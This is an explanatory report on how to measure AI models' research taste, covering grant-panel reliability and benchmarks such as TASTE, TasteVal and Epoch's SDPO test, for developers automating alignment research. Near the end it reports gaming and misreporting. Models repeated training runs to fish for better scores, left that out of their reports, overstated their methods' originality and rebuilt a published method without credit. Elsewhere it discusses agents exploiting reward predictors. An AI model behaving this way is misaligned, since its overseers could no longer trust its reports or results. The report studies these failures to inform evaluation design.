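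Suppose a developer can fund two of three projects. Projects A and B will work only if a model's written reasoning reveals its plans. There is a 40% chance that it does, and if so, each project has a 75% chance of working, which gives each a 30% chance overall. Project C has a 20% chance of working whether or not the reasoning reveals the model's plans. Funding A and B gives a 37.5% chance that at least one project works, while funding A and C gives 44%. A developer that funded the two proposals with the highest individual chances would therefore choose the worse pair.

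Breadth matters particularly with AI agents because they can converge on a few approaches, as the undirected team did in the weak-to-strong experiment. Grading proposals one at a time would not reveal this convergence. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) instead compares the distribution of AI-generated ideas with that of ideas in human-written papers, and a developer could do the same with an agent's agenda.

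An agenda's value also depends on what other people are working on. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a research fund called the Alignment Project. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* deliberately concentrates on areas that AISI thinks the field underrates. By that standard, a decent proposal in a neglected area can be worth more than a better one in a crowded area. AISI acknowledges that many of the agenda's questions concern scalable oversight and debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge, and says it wants to develop other areas in similar detail.

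Someone grading an agenda should list the assumptions that several projects share and check whether any project tests them early. They should also ask what the developer would still not know about its next model if every project succeeded. For example, an agenda might produce ten ways to detect lying but no evidence of how a model behaves when it has a real opportunity to do harm.

### What an alignment funder asks for

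The Alignment Project had £15 million to distribute, typically in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five questions for the first round of selection:

- Is the proposal relevant to the fund's priorities, with a well-defined problem?
- Is it feasible within the proposed time and budget?
- Is it innovative, going beyond incremental improvements to existing work?
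- Is it actionable, with tangible outputs and a plan for getting them used?
- Are the team and the resources it requests likely to deliver?

Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks improving their proposals with an expert the fund assigned. A separate panel made the final assessment, and each of the fund's backers could also score applications by its own criteria. The guidance doesn't list the weight given to each question. UK AISI has since closed the fund to applications and says it is unlikely to run a similar one in 2026.

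These are sensible questions for human applicants, but a developer would need to adapt them for agents. Reviewers can answer the question about the team from its previous work. An agent's record only covers work that somebody could grade, so it is weak evidence of how the agent will do on a fuzzy problem. The preference for innovation would also count against replications, which are one of the better safeguards for research by agents. None of the five questions covers whether a negative result would be informative, so a developer that wants to hear bad news about its models should add one that does.

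### How well grant panels agree

Research funders have used expert panels for decades, so there is a large literature on their reliability. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than from the reviewers or chance. Researchers commonly treat 0.75 as good.

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, report that earlier studies put the figure for a single reviewer between 0.17 and 0.37. Averaging over more reviewers helps. If one reviewer has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* reviewers has a reliability of

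kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With *r* between 0.17 and 0.37, a funder would need between 6 and 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75.

Some results show even less agreement. Pier and colleagues (2018) had reviewers evaluate the same applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites that study as evidence that agreement between grant reviewers "approaches zero".

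Hesselberg and colleagues' own data covers 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. Average reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.65 across funders. Only 3.1% of the disagreement among reviewers came from some reviewers consistently disagreeing more than others, so replacing or retraining those reviewers would not help much. Reviewers with specialist knowledge disagreed slightly more than general panel members. Most of the disagreement was specific to the application, and Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured reviews to bring only small improvements.

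Like conference reviewers, grant reviewers agree more easily about weak submissions than strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016), pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones when judging whether each was good enough to fund. This is partly due to where the funding threshold lay, because two reviewers can differ a lot about a poor application and still both reject it, whereas a small difference over a strong one can put them on opposite sides of the threshold.

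This uncertainty can change most of the winners. *Applicants as reviewers* compares a conventional panel with a system in which applicants grade one another's proposals. From the same proposals, the panel chose 11 and the applicants chose 10, with only three in common. The panel had shortlisted nine of the applicants' ten choices, so the two processes disagreed mainly about which of the plausible proposals were best.

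### Whether panel scores predict results

A review panel's combined score could be a good forecast even if the reviewers disagree. Li and Agha (2015) tested how well panel scores predicted the results of over 130,000 projects that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, and found that projects with better scores consistently produced more publications and citations.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data. They pointed out that it included many projects with scores too poor to win funding today, so they looked only at the 102,740 in the top 20 percentiles. Among those, the score explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. If you picked one grant with above-average citations and one with below-average citations, the more cited one would have the better score about 54% of the time,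 compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

The two analyses are compatible because panels can separate strong applications from weak ones but not rank the strong ones. Scores still contain a little information about the strong ones. Fang and colleagues' figures imply that a score 10 percentiles better went with about 96 more citations on average. That is small compared with the standard deviation between grants, about 600 citations, so it hardly helps in choosing between two projects, though it could matter to someone choosing hundreds. The true effect may be smaller, because recent grants tended to have better scores and benefited from a general rise in citations.

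Both analyses cover only projects that won funding, so they can't show what the rejected ones would have produced, a gap that human funders find hard to fill. They also judge success by publications and citations, which are poor measures of whether research is right.

Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers should identify the top 20% of applications and that the funder should then choose among them at random or according to its priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for one type of grant. A developer with AI agents could also use a lottery to test whether grades predict results. Running a project with agents is fairly cheap, so the developer could carry out a random sample of proposals, including some with low grades. This only works where someone can judge the results.

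### Ideas before and after someone carries them out

Si, Hashimoto and Yang had found in an earlier study that experts rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), they recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea to carry out. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

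These are the average scores, from 1 to 10, before and after.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every measure but ended up lower on all of them. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores, although with only 43 projects the final difference was not significant. Initial and final scores were only weakly correlated for most measures, and for AI ideas the correlation for excitement was moderately negative.

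Si and colleagues read the reviews to find out why. Reviewers who saw only the idea often assumed that the method would work. Reviewers who saw the results could tell when it hadn't, and they also noticed missing comparisons, poor choices of metric and high computing costs. Reviewers had given some AI ideas credit for proposing expensive studies with human participants, which the researchers then replaced with automated ones. But this affected only six ideas, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

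The people who carried out the AI ideas spent less time on them, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for the human ideas. That may have lowered the scores a little, but reviewers rated the two groups about equally for code quality and for faithfulness to the original idea. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, and every idea concerned new ways of prompting language models, so the gap may differ in size for current agents and for alignment research.

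The study still shows how a proposal can earn a high grade by promising more than it can deliver. Si and colleagues suggest training a model to predict how well ideas will turn out, then rewarding agents for ideas with better predicted results. That would be safer than rewarding agents for reviewers' first impressions, but the agents could still learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes. The developer would therefore have to keep carrying out some of the ideas to check the predictions.

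### TASTE

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could judge alignment proposals as experienced researchers do. The team started with 93 human-written proposals from Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred the questions that might have motivated these proposals. The team then added some questions of their own and removed weak ones, leaving 45.

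Claude wrote 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of automated selection with human feedback reduced these to three per question, 135 in total. The selection favoured proposals that resembled the human-written ones. The team thought this improved quality but acknowledged that it reduced novelty.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety then graded the proposals, with four researchers on each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1, a typical language model's idea, to 5, an idea worthy of a full-time alignment researcher, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

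To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preference between two proposals with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. Random choices would agree half the time.

| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion and filtering for strong confidence together raised agreement from 53% to 68%. With discussion alone, overall agreement fell slightly. Among confident researchers, agreement rose by nine points, but there were only 65 comparisons after discussion, so much of the rise could be chance. Averaging the two partners' original scores did not improve agreement, which is some evidence in favour of discussion. It seems reasonable for a developer to ask graders how confident they are, and discussion probably makes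 the confident answers more reliable.

The final benchmark uses only pairs in which a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. That left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten pairs, which reduced the benchmark to 92.

Many of these pairs combine proposals for different questions, and often no other researcher had graded both. To estimate human performance, the team took one score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the original grader, and checked which proposal scored higher. Excluding ties, this matched the original grader's preference 77% of the time. The estimate could have ranged from 70% to 82%, depending on which pairs the ten-appearance limit removed. When the same second researcher had scored both proposals, the match rate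 was 83%, but this covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

### How AI models did on TASTE

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. The other 18 models scored between 41% and 59%, all within the range that guessing could produce. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the ranking is unreliable. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning setting to 60% at the highest. These scores date from August 2026 and do not cover later models such as Fable 5.2.

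A single model does worse than the researchers, but the comparison is a little unfair because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague and the models had not.

One of the two biases Baig and colleagues found was that some models were sensitive to the order of the proposals. Swapping them changed one model's stated probabilities by 25 percentage points on average. The scores above average over both orders, but models that were more sensitive to order also tended to be less accurate.

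Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although both people and models were instructed to ignore this and judge the idea itself. When two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on how well each proposal answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on the same-question pairs by an average of 17 points. There were only 18 such pairs, but hiding the question is easy to try when using an AI model to grade proposals.

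A further experiment suggests that models don't use all their relevant judgements when choosing between proposals. When asked which proposal in each pair was more novel, models gave answers that were moderately correlated with the researchers' preferences but had little connection to the models' own preferences. Those followed the models' judgements of importance, which predicted the researchers' choices less well. A developer might therefore get better grades by asking a model about each quality separately and using the researchers' judgements to work out how to combine the answers.

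Researchers don't always recognise AI-written proposals or rate them below human ones. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals, which they had picked as the best of 40, in the real selection process for the Fellows Program without telling the reviewers. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other came last, and nobody noticed that an AI system had written them. The team takes this partly as evidence that models can produce good proposals and partly as a sign of how little reviewers can tell in the time they have.

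### What filtering for agreement leaves out

The 92 pairs cover only 50 of the 135 proposals. Filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the cases where a developer would most want help.

An AI model sorted 129 of the researchers' disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, someone had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can clear up these mistakes. But in 23% the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave, and in 21% they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. A few minutes' conversation is unlikely to settle these disagreements, and a benchmark that requires confident judgements and large score gaps will contain fewer of them. A high score on TASTE would show that a model can recognise fairly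 clear differences in quality, but it would be weaker evidence that the model could choose between two serious proposals that depend on how a future system behaves.

The remaining labels also come from very few people. Two researchers supplied 65 of the 92, and all ten researchers came through two AI safety organisations, the fellowship programme MATS and the research centre Constellation. Hesselberg and colleagues point out that very high agreement can be a warning that reviewers are too alike to notice each other's oversights.

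As with conference reviewers, agreement among researchers does not show that they are right. Suppose each researcher picks the better proposal 87% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two of them will agree on about 77% of pairs (0.87² + 0.13²). Now suppose that on 30% of pairs, a false belief they all share makes each of them pick the worse proposal 87% of the time. They will still agree on 77% of pairs but be right on only 65%. A judge who was always right would match only 65% of their labels, and so would look worse than the researchers.

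Nobody has carried out the 135 proposals, so we can't say which case TASTE is closer to. A developer could find out more by having agents run some of the pairs and experts judge the results blind, as Si and colleagues did. Until then, TASTE measures how well a model predicts the opinions of a small group of alignment researchers. A model that does this well would be useful for sorting a large number of proposals before people read them. If its predictions were used as a reward, agents would learn to write what those researchers already like.

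### Learning from journals' decisions

Even a few hundred expert judgements are expensive to collect, but journals have already made millions of publication decisions. Gong and colleagues used these decisions to train models to grade research ideas in eight social sciences. They reduced published articles to short pitches that contained the question and the theory but not the methods, results or authors. Each model had to predict which of four tiers of journal had published the article, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

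In management research, the best model the team trained was right 59.2% of the time. Eleven leading general-purpose models averaged 31.1%. The team also asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to grade the same pitches. They were right 36.2% of the time individually and 41.6% by majority vote, excluding ties. Accuracy in other fields ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

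The winning model had only 4 billion parameters and was cheap to train. The trained models' confidence also indicated when they were likely to be right. On the tenth of pitches where their confidence was highest, their accuracy averaged 94.6% across the eight fields. Gong and colleagues propose using the models for triage, so that people can concentrate on the uncertain cases.

The result does not show that the models judge ideas better than editors do. Each model learned from thousands of pitches labelled with the journal's tier, the same label the test asked for, while the editors had no such practice. A journal's tier is also only a proxy for quality, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that models trained this way may inherit journals' preference for familiar work over novel work. Every pitch came from a published article, so the data included no ideas that every journal would reject.

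Some evidence suggests that the wording of the pitches mattered. When the team shortened them to a brief statement of the idea, one small model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, though a larger model's fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%. An agent rewarded by the smaller model might well learn to imitate the style of top journals without having better ideas.

The method would also be hard to copy in alignment research, because the field is young and much of its work appears on company blogs and forums that do not sort it into tiers. A developer could train a model on its own past funding decisions, but the model would then learn to repeat its mistakes. Standards also change over time. A model trained only on management articles from 2015 to 2020 was right 46.7% of the time on recent articles, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer ones. The version trained on older articles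 also rated too many ideas as exceptional.

### Choosing the question and designing the study

Most of these grades combine strategic taste, which includes choosing a good problem, with tactical taste, which includes designing an experiment to solve it. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure research taste, makes this distinction. AI models seem to have improved much faster at designing experiments than at choosing problems.

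The clearest evidence comes from political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) describe SnyderBench, a test named after the political economist Jim Snyder. They gave 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste and asked them to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. AI graders and human PhD candidates then compared each proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. They judged separately which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach them more about something important.

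GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Almost all of the leading models from 2026 did better than Snyder on design, because they had learned to look for natural experiments, in which an outside event changes one group's circumstances but not another's. Earlier models mostly suggested cruder comparisons, such as between states that had adopted a policy and states that hadn't. But the graders still tended to find the questions in Snyder's papers more valuable.

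Models may not yet be able to identify what makes a political question important. Hall and Myers also suggest there may be no shared standard to learn, because their human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. If so, even a perfect model could not reliably win. The design results are also limited, because some of Snyder's papers are decades old and nobody carried out the models' proposals. The proposals could prove less appealing in practice, as the ideas in Si and colleagues' study did.

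Alignment researchers may agree more about research questions than political scientists do, but TASTE gives little reason to assume so. A developer should therefore grade the question and the design separately, so that a clever experiment cannot make up for a question that doesn't matter. It can give agents more freedom over design, where *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) also found that the best model outperformed human experts once someone else had chosen the problem. For the choice of question, the developer would do better to record each expert's reasons and fund some proposals they disagree on than to rely only on their average score.

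## Measuring research taste by experimental results

Experts often disagree about which proposal is better, and can be wrong even when they agree. Some researchers have therefore tried to measure research taste without asking for anyone's opinion. They score the results of experiments that a model chose, ask the model to predict results it hasn't seen, or compare its ideas with what human researchers went on to do.

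The most direct of these tests is TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026. It measures skill in designing experiments and interpreting their results, but not in choosing problems.

### How TasteVal works

A model that programs badly could get poor results from well-chosen experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn separate the two skills by dividing the work between two agents. The model under test acts as the Researcher, which describes each experiment in words and draws conclusions from the result. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the numbers. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether it is working for a person or a model.

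Two AI monitors keep the roles separate. One rejects descriptions that contain code or are so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. The other rejects reports in which the Coder interprets the results or suggests what to try next.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that future models can't learn them during training, but they published one example task they had decided not to use. In that task, the Researcher gets about 5 billion tokens (fragments of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score depends on how well the trained model predicts new text in all nine languages. The real tasks include modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts.

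Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and last up to 120 hours overall. The Researcher sees a validation score after each experiment. Its final result comes from separate test data, and the Researcher never sees a score on that data.

To set a human baseline, 24 experts worked as Researchers with the same Coder and the same limits. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task. The best attempt became the baseline, which is a demanding standard because a model's result is an average over six attempts.

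### The compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn define experimental taste by how much compute it saves in experiments. Their compute multiplier is the hours of compute the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the hours the model needed to reach the same score.

Suppose the expert reaches a score of 1 after the full 40 hours, while a model reaches 1 after 20 hours and finishes with 1.5. The highest score that both reached is 1, so the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If a weaker model finishes with 0.8 after 40 hours, and the expert reached 0.8 after 10, that model's multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. The overall multiplier is the geometric mean across tasks, so a multiplier of 4 on one task and 1 on another would average to 2.

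They also calculate a performance multiplier, which ignores speed. It places the final score on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1. The first model in the example would have a performance multiplier of 1.5.

| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
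| Best human expert | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5's compute multiplier runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 probably used experiments more efficiently than the best experts, but its advantage could be small or more than fourfold. The interval is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between them. Opus 5.5 refused one of the tasks, but its multiplier is almost the same (2.25) when that task is excluded.

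An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the Coder and computing, compared with $9,123 for an attempt by an expert. A developer could run about 30 of the model's attempts for the price of one expert's and keep the best, so comparing single attempts may understate what the model can do for the same money.

### Two rates of progress from the same runs

Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores, measured by the performance multiplier, have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no statistically significant change in pace.

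These figures cover different periods, but the difference remains over the same period. Between GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold, from 0.28 to 2.30, while the performance multiplier rose only 1.6-fold, from 0.70 to 1.14.

This happens because progress on a task usually slows down as the score rises. Suppose an expert reaches 0.9 after 10 hours and 1 after 40 hours. A model that finishes with 0.9 after 40 hours has a compute multiplier of 10/40 = 0.25. A slightly better model that reaches 1 after 20 hours and finishes with 1.05 has a multiplier of 40/20 = 2. The second model's final score is 17% higher, but its compute multiplier is eight times as high.

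Neither figure is the true rate at which taste is improving. The compute multiplier is more useful for forecasting how much research a developer can do with a limited number of chips. Final scores matter more to a developer that wants a better safety method, because finding almost the same method in an eighth of the time may not make its models much safer. But a doubling of the final score has no fixed meaning, because the ratio between two scores depends on how weak a solution the designers chose as zero.

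### Objections to this definition of taste

TasteVal leaves out choosing a problem, which is a large part of research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge this limitation, and say that forecasts based on their trend will predict progress that is too fast if models improve more slowly at choosing problems than at the skills TasteVal measures.

TasteVal also does little to reward originality. Fable 5 sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty and found that every major component already existed in the literature. The submissions from more efficient runs mostly combined published techniques. So did the experts' submissions, of which 72% were combinations, 20% were standard recipes and 8% were modifications of existing techniques. The tasks may not require new ideas, in which case TasteVal can't show whether a model can have one.

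Another problem is that the 40-hour budget covers experiments but not the Researcher's own thinking. Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest. Leaving thinking out of the budget is fair if chips for experiments are the scarce resource, but the score then mixes good judgement with how much the model thinks.

A clear score also makes the tasks easier than most research. Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four tasks, in which the Researcher knew the general aim but not how its work would be scored, and had no validation data. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts did only the normal versions, and they might also have been slower on the messy ones.

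Perhaps the most worrying finding for safety research is that models can score well despite poor scientific habits. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, yet it beat the expert baseline. Mistaking noise for progress does limited harm in TasteVal, because it only wastes a few hours and the test data corrects the final score. In a study of whether a model is safe, the same mistake could make the conclusion wrong.

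### Predicting results before running the experiment

A researcher who can predict how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. This suggests testing taste with fewer resources by having a model read about two ideas and predict which one will work better.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built such a test from conference papers. Each question describes two methods that the same paper compared, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and the correct answer is the method that won on more benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool that searched earlier papers. The model then picked the winning method in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

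Without this training, GPT-4.1 was right on 52% of pairs, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. That may be too harsh, because they asked about each pair twice, once in each order, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the winner both times. A model that guessed independently each time would be right on only 25%.

The study also compared the trained system with 25 experts on 45 pairs about language models. The system was right on 29 pairs, and a majority vote of five experts was right on 22. Chance could explain much of the seven-pair gap, but the experts' score suggests they find this task very hard. They had nine minutes per pair on average and could not run anything.

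A harder test used unpublished ideas, including some from an AI agent, that researchers had carried out for Si and colleagues. The system was right on 21 of 33 pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Each pair compared a new idea with an existing method, so if most new ideas failed, a model could have scored well by always choosing the existing method.

Wen and colleagues suggest using their system as a reward for agents that generate ideas, but agents could probably exploit it. The system tends to favour more complicated and more specialised ideas. Across the 289 features of this kind that the researchers checked, it was right on average 81% of the time when the winning idea had the feature and 69% when it didn't. An agent could therefore raise its reward by making its ideas look more complicated.

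Even if the predictions were perfect, an agent would earn the most reward by proposing small, safe improvements, because the system predicts which idea will perform better but not by how much. The agent would also get no credit for an experiment that is likely to fail but would teach people something important, such as a test that might show a safety method doesn't work.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) keeps the same format but trains much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. Both datasets come from published comparisons, so they contain few of the ideas that researchers tried and abandoned.

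Jaffe and Sherburn avoided much of this bias by using experiments from TasteVal, whether or not the experiments had improved the score. For each of 1,173 experiments, they gave models a description and the earlier results from the same run, and asked them to predict the score. They measured errors relative to how much scores had typically changed from one experiment to the next. Predicting no change from the last score gave an average error of 0.61. Because results vary when an experiment is repeated, even a perfect forecaster would have an average error of at least 0.21. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors, and if the trend continues, future models will close 90% of it by about 2030.

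### Recovering the experiments in a safety paper

Many questions in alignment research have no score to predict. A good paper on such a question makes a claim and then tests other explanations for the result. Choosing those tests takes taste. One group of researchers tried to measure this taste by hiding most of the experiments in four alignment papers from 2026 and asking seven models to propose what was missing.

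Claude Opus 4.8 split each paper into claims and removed everything except the main claim. The models then proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments per attempt, and Opus 4.8 judged whether each proposal matched a hidden experiment. A match had to change the same thing and measure it in a similar way, but the model proposing it didn't have to predict the result correctly.

The results depended more on the paper than on the model. Between them, the models recovered all 8 hidden claims for a paper about training models on descriptions of the values they should have. They recovered only 2 of 7 for a paper about models that behave well in ordinary tests but misbehave when a prompt resembles their harmful training data. For the other two papers, they recovered 11 of 12 and 7 of 9.

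In the paper where the models recovered only 2 of 7 claims, the five they missed all concerned inoculation prompting, a technique in which training prompts openly ask for bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to show it without being asked. This technique was not an obvious next step from the main claim. The models' other suggestions were often reasonable. One was to reverse the training data, so that the topic previously linked to harmful answers became the harmless one. That would be a useful control, but it scored nothing because the paper didn't include it. Rewarding agents for matches would teach them to reproduce the experiments that people happened to choose.

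A researcher building a similar benchmark criticised the study's check for memorisation, which asked models whether they recognised a paper. The check wrongly flagged Claude Haiku 4.5, which was released before the paper was. The critic doubted that any model had memorised the papers, and so did not think this error alone undermined the results. The critic was more concerned that the study used few papers and made only four attempts for each combination of model, paper and number of proposals, and also suspected that better prompting would have produced better proposals. The study's author accepted that the check was poor and ran another, which asked models to name each paper's authors. This is still an indirect test, since a model can remember an experiment without remembering who ran it.

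The critic's own benchmark focuses on experiments that a paper needs to support its main claim, though it also includes some follow-up work. This focus seems fairer, because omitting an essential control is a mistake, while preferring a different extension may not be. It would also help to give human researchers the same test, because without their scores it is hard to say whether recovering 2 of 7 claims is poor.

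### Comparing agents with a whole field

A single paper is a narrow standard because its authors could have done many other things. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares agents with everyone working in a field. The researchers gave agents the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas, including code generation and machine learning systems, and collected more than 90,000 research proposals. They compared these with papers people published between January and August 2026.

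An AI judge compares five parts of each proposal and paper: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A match counts for more on parts where human papers rarely match each other. If a fraction *p* of human papers match another human paper on a part, that part has a weight of −log₂ *p*, so the weight is 1 if half of them match and 6 if only 1 in 64 do.

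The agents' ideas matched the human papers only 18% as well as the human papers matched one another, and the literature they cited matched 26% as well. The agents often found the same problems as people but rarely the same approaches or plans. However, the human papers don't resemble one another much either. On average, other human papers matched only 11–14% of a human paper's ideas, depending on the area.

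An agent might score badly because it had better ideas than the field did. To check this, Zhong and colleagues had experts review the agents' proposals and human papers without knowing which was which. Proposals that matched no human paper got the worst reviews, so most of them were probably not good ideas that the field had missed. But the comparison favours people, because researchers tend to publish ideas that worked, and those publishing in 2026 could also read work from that year, which the agents could not.

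One result casts doubt on the score. When the agents had no guidance about topics, Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025, matched human ideas better than Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from July 2026, in three of the four areas. In machine learning systems, Scout scored 4.3% and Flash-Lite scored 1.4%. The older model may have had better taste, or its proposals may have been vaguer and so easier to match. Several of the models Zhong and colleagues tested were cheaper ones, so the results are weak evidence about the best agents.

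A developer that used this score as a reward would train agents to agree with the majority of researchers. An agent would lose points for noticing an important risk that most researchers in a field are neglecting.

Measures based on citations have the same problem in a stronger form. TastyBench, from December 2025, asked models to compare 38 papers on reinforcement learning from early 2024 and tested whether their rankings matched how quickly each paper had gained citations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were all bad at this. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could read each paper's introduction and methods, the correlation rose to about 0.5, but those sections often hint at the results. TastyBench describes citation speed as a flawed measure and had no human scores for comparison. Papers also gain citations quickly when their topic is fashionable, so a model could do well by recognising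 fashionable topics.

*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) covers six disciplines and replaces citation speed with an index that combines seven measures. Models generally predicted a paper's index better when they could use tools to look up publication data. The index is itself built from publication data, so the improvement is unsurprising and may reflect skill in looking up a paper's reputation more than skill in judging its ideas.

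### Reinventing a recent training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The test measures whether an agent can invent a training method as effective as one that people recently invented. To avoid rewarding imitation, it scores the improvement from the agent's method rather than its resemblance to the human one, so the agent can use any approach.

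The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). When a model learns to write code by trial and error, the only feedback is often whether each attempt passed. SDPO also lets the model learn from written feedback, such as an error message that explains why the attempt failed.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved at most 35% of SDPO's improvement. That fell to 15% after Owen and Bye accounted for slower training and excluded gains that didn't come from a better method. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

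When they made little progress, both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It barely mentioned them in its report, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them at all. Both also presented their methods as more original than they were. Rewarding agents for the raw improvement would have rewarded this behaviour, so people still had to work out where each gain came from.

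This result seems to conflict with TasteVal, where the best models beat experts. This is partly because newer models did better on TasteVal, and the Epoch test did not include Opus 5.5. The tasks also differ, since TasteVal rewards good use of known techniques, while the Epoch test requires an improvement as large as the one a new technique produced. SDPO is also a hard standard because Epoch chose it after it had succeeded. Many researchers given the same problem would not have invented anything as good, and Epoch did not give the task to a group of people.

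Epoch also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, even though both already had the idea. A low score on this test can therefore come from weak implementation as well as a lack of ideas. TasteVal avoids this confusion by using a separate Coder. Epoch would also need a new paper for each generation of models, since later models may have trained on the old one, and a single paper is too few to give a reliable score.

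### Whether taste carries over to alignment

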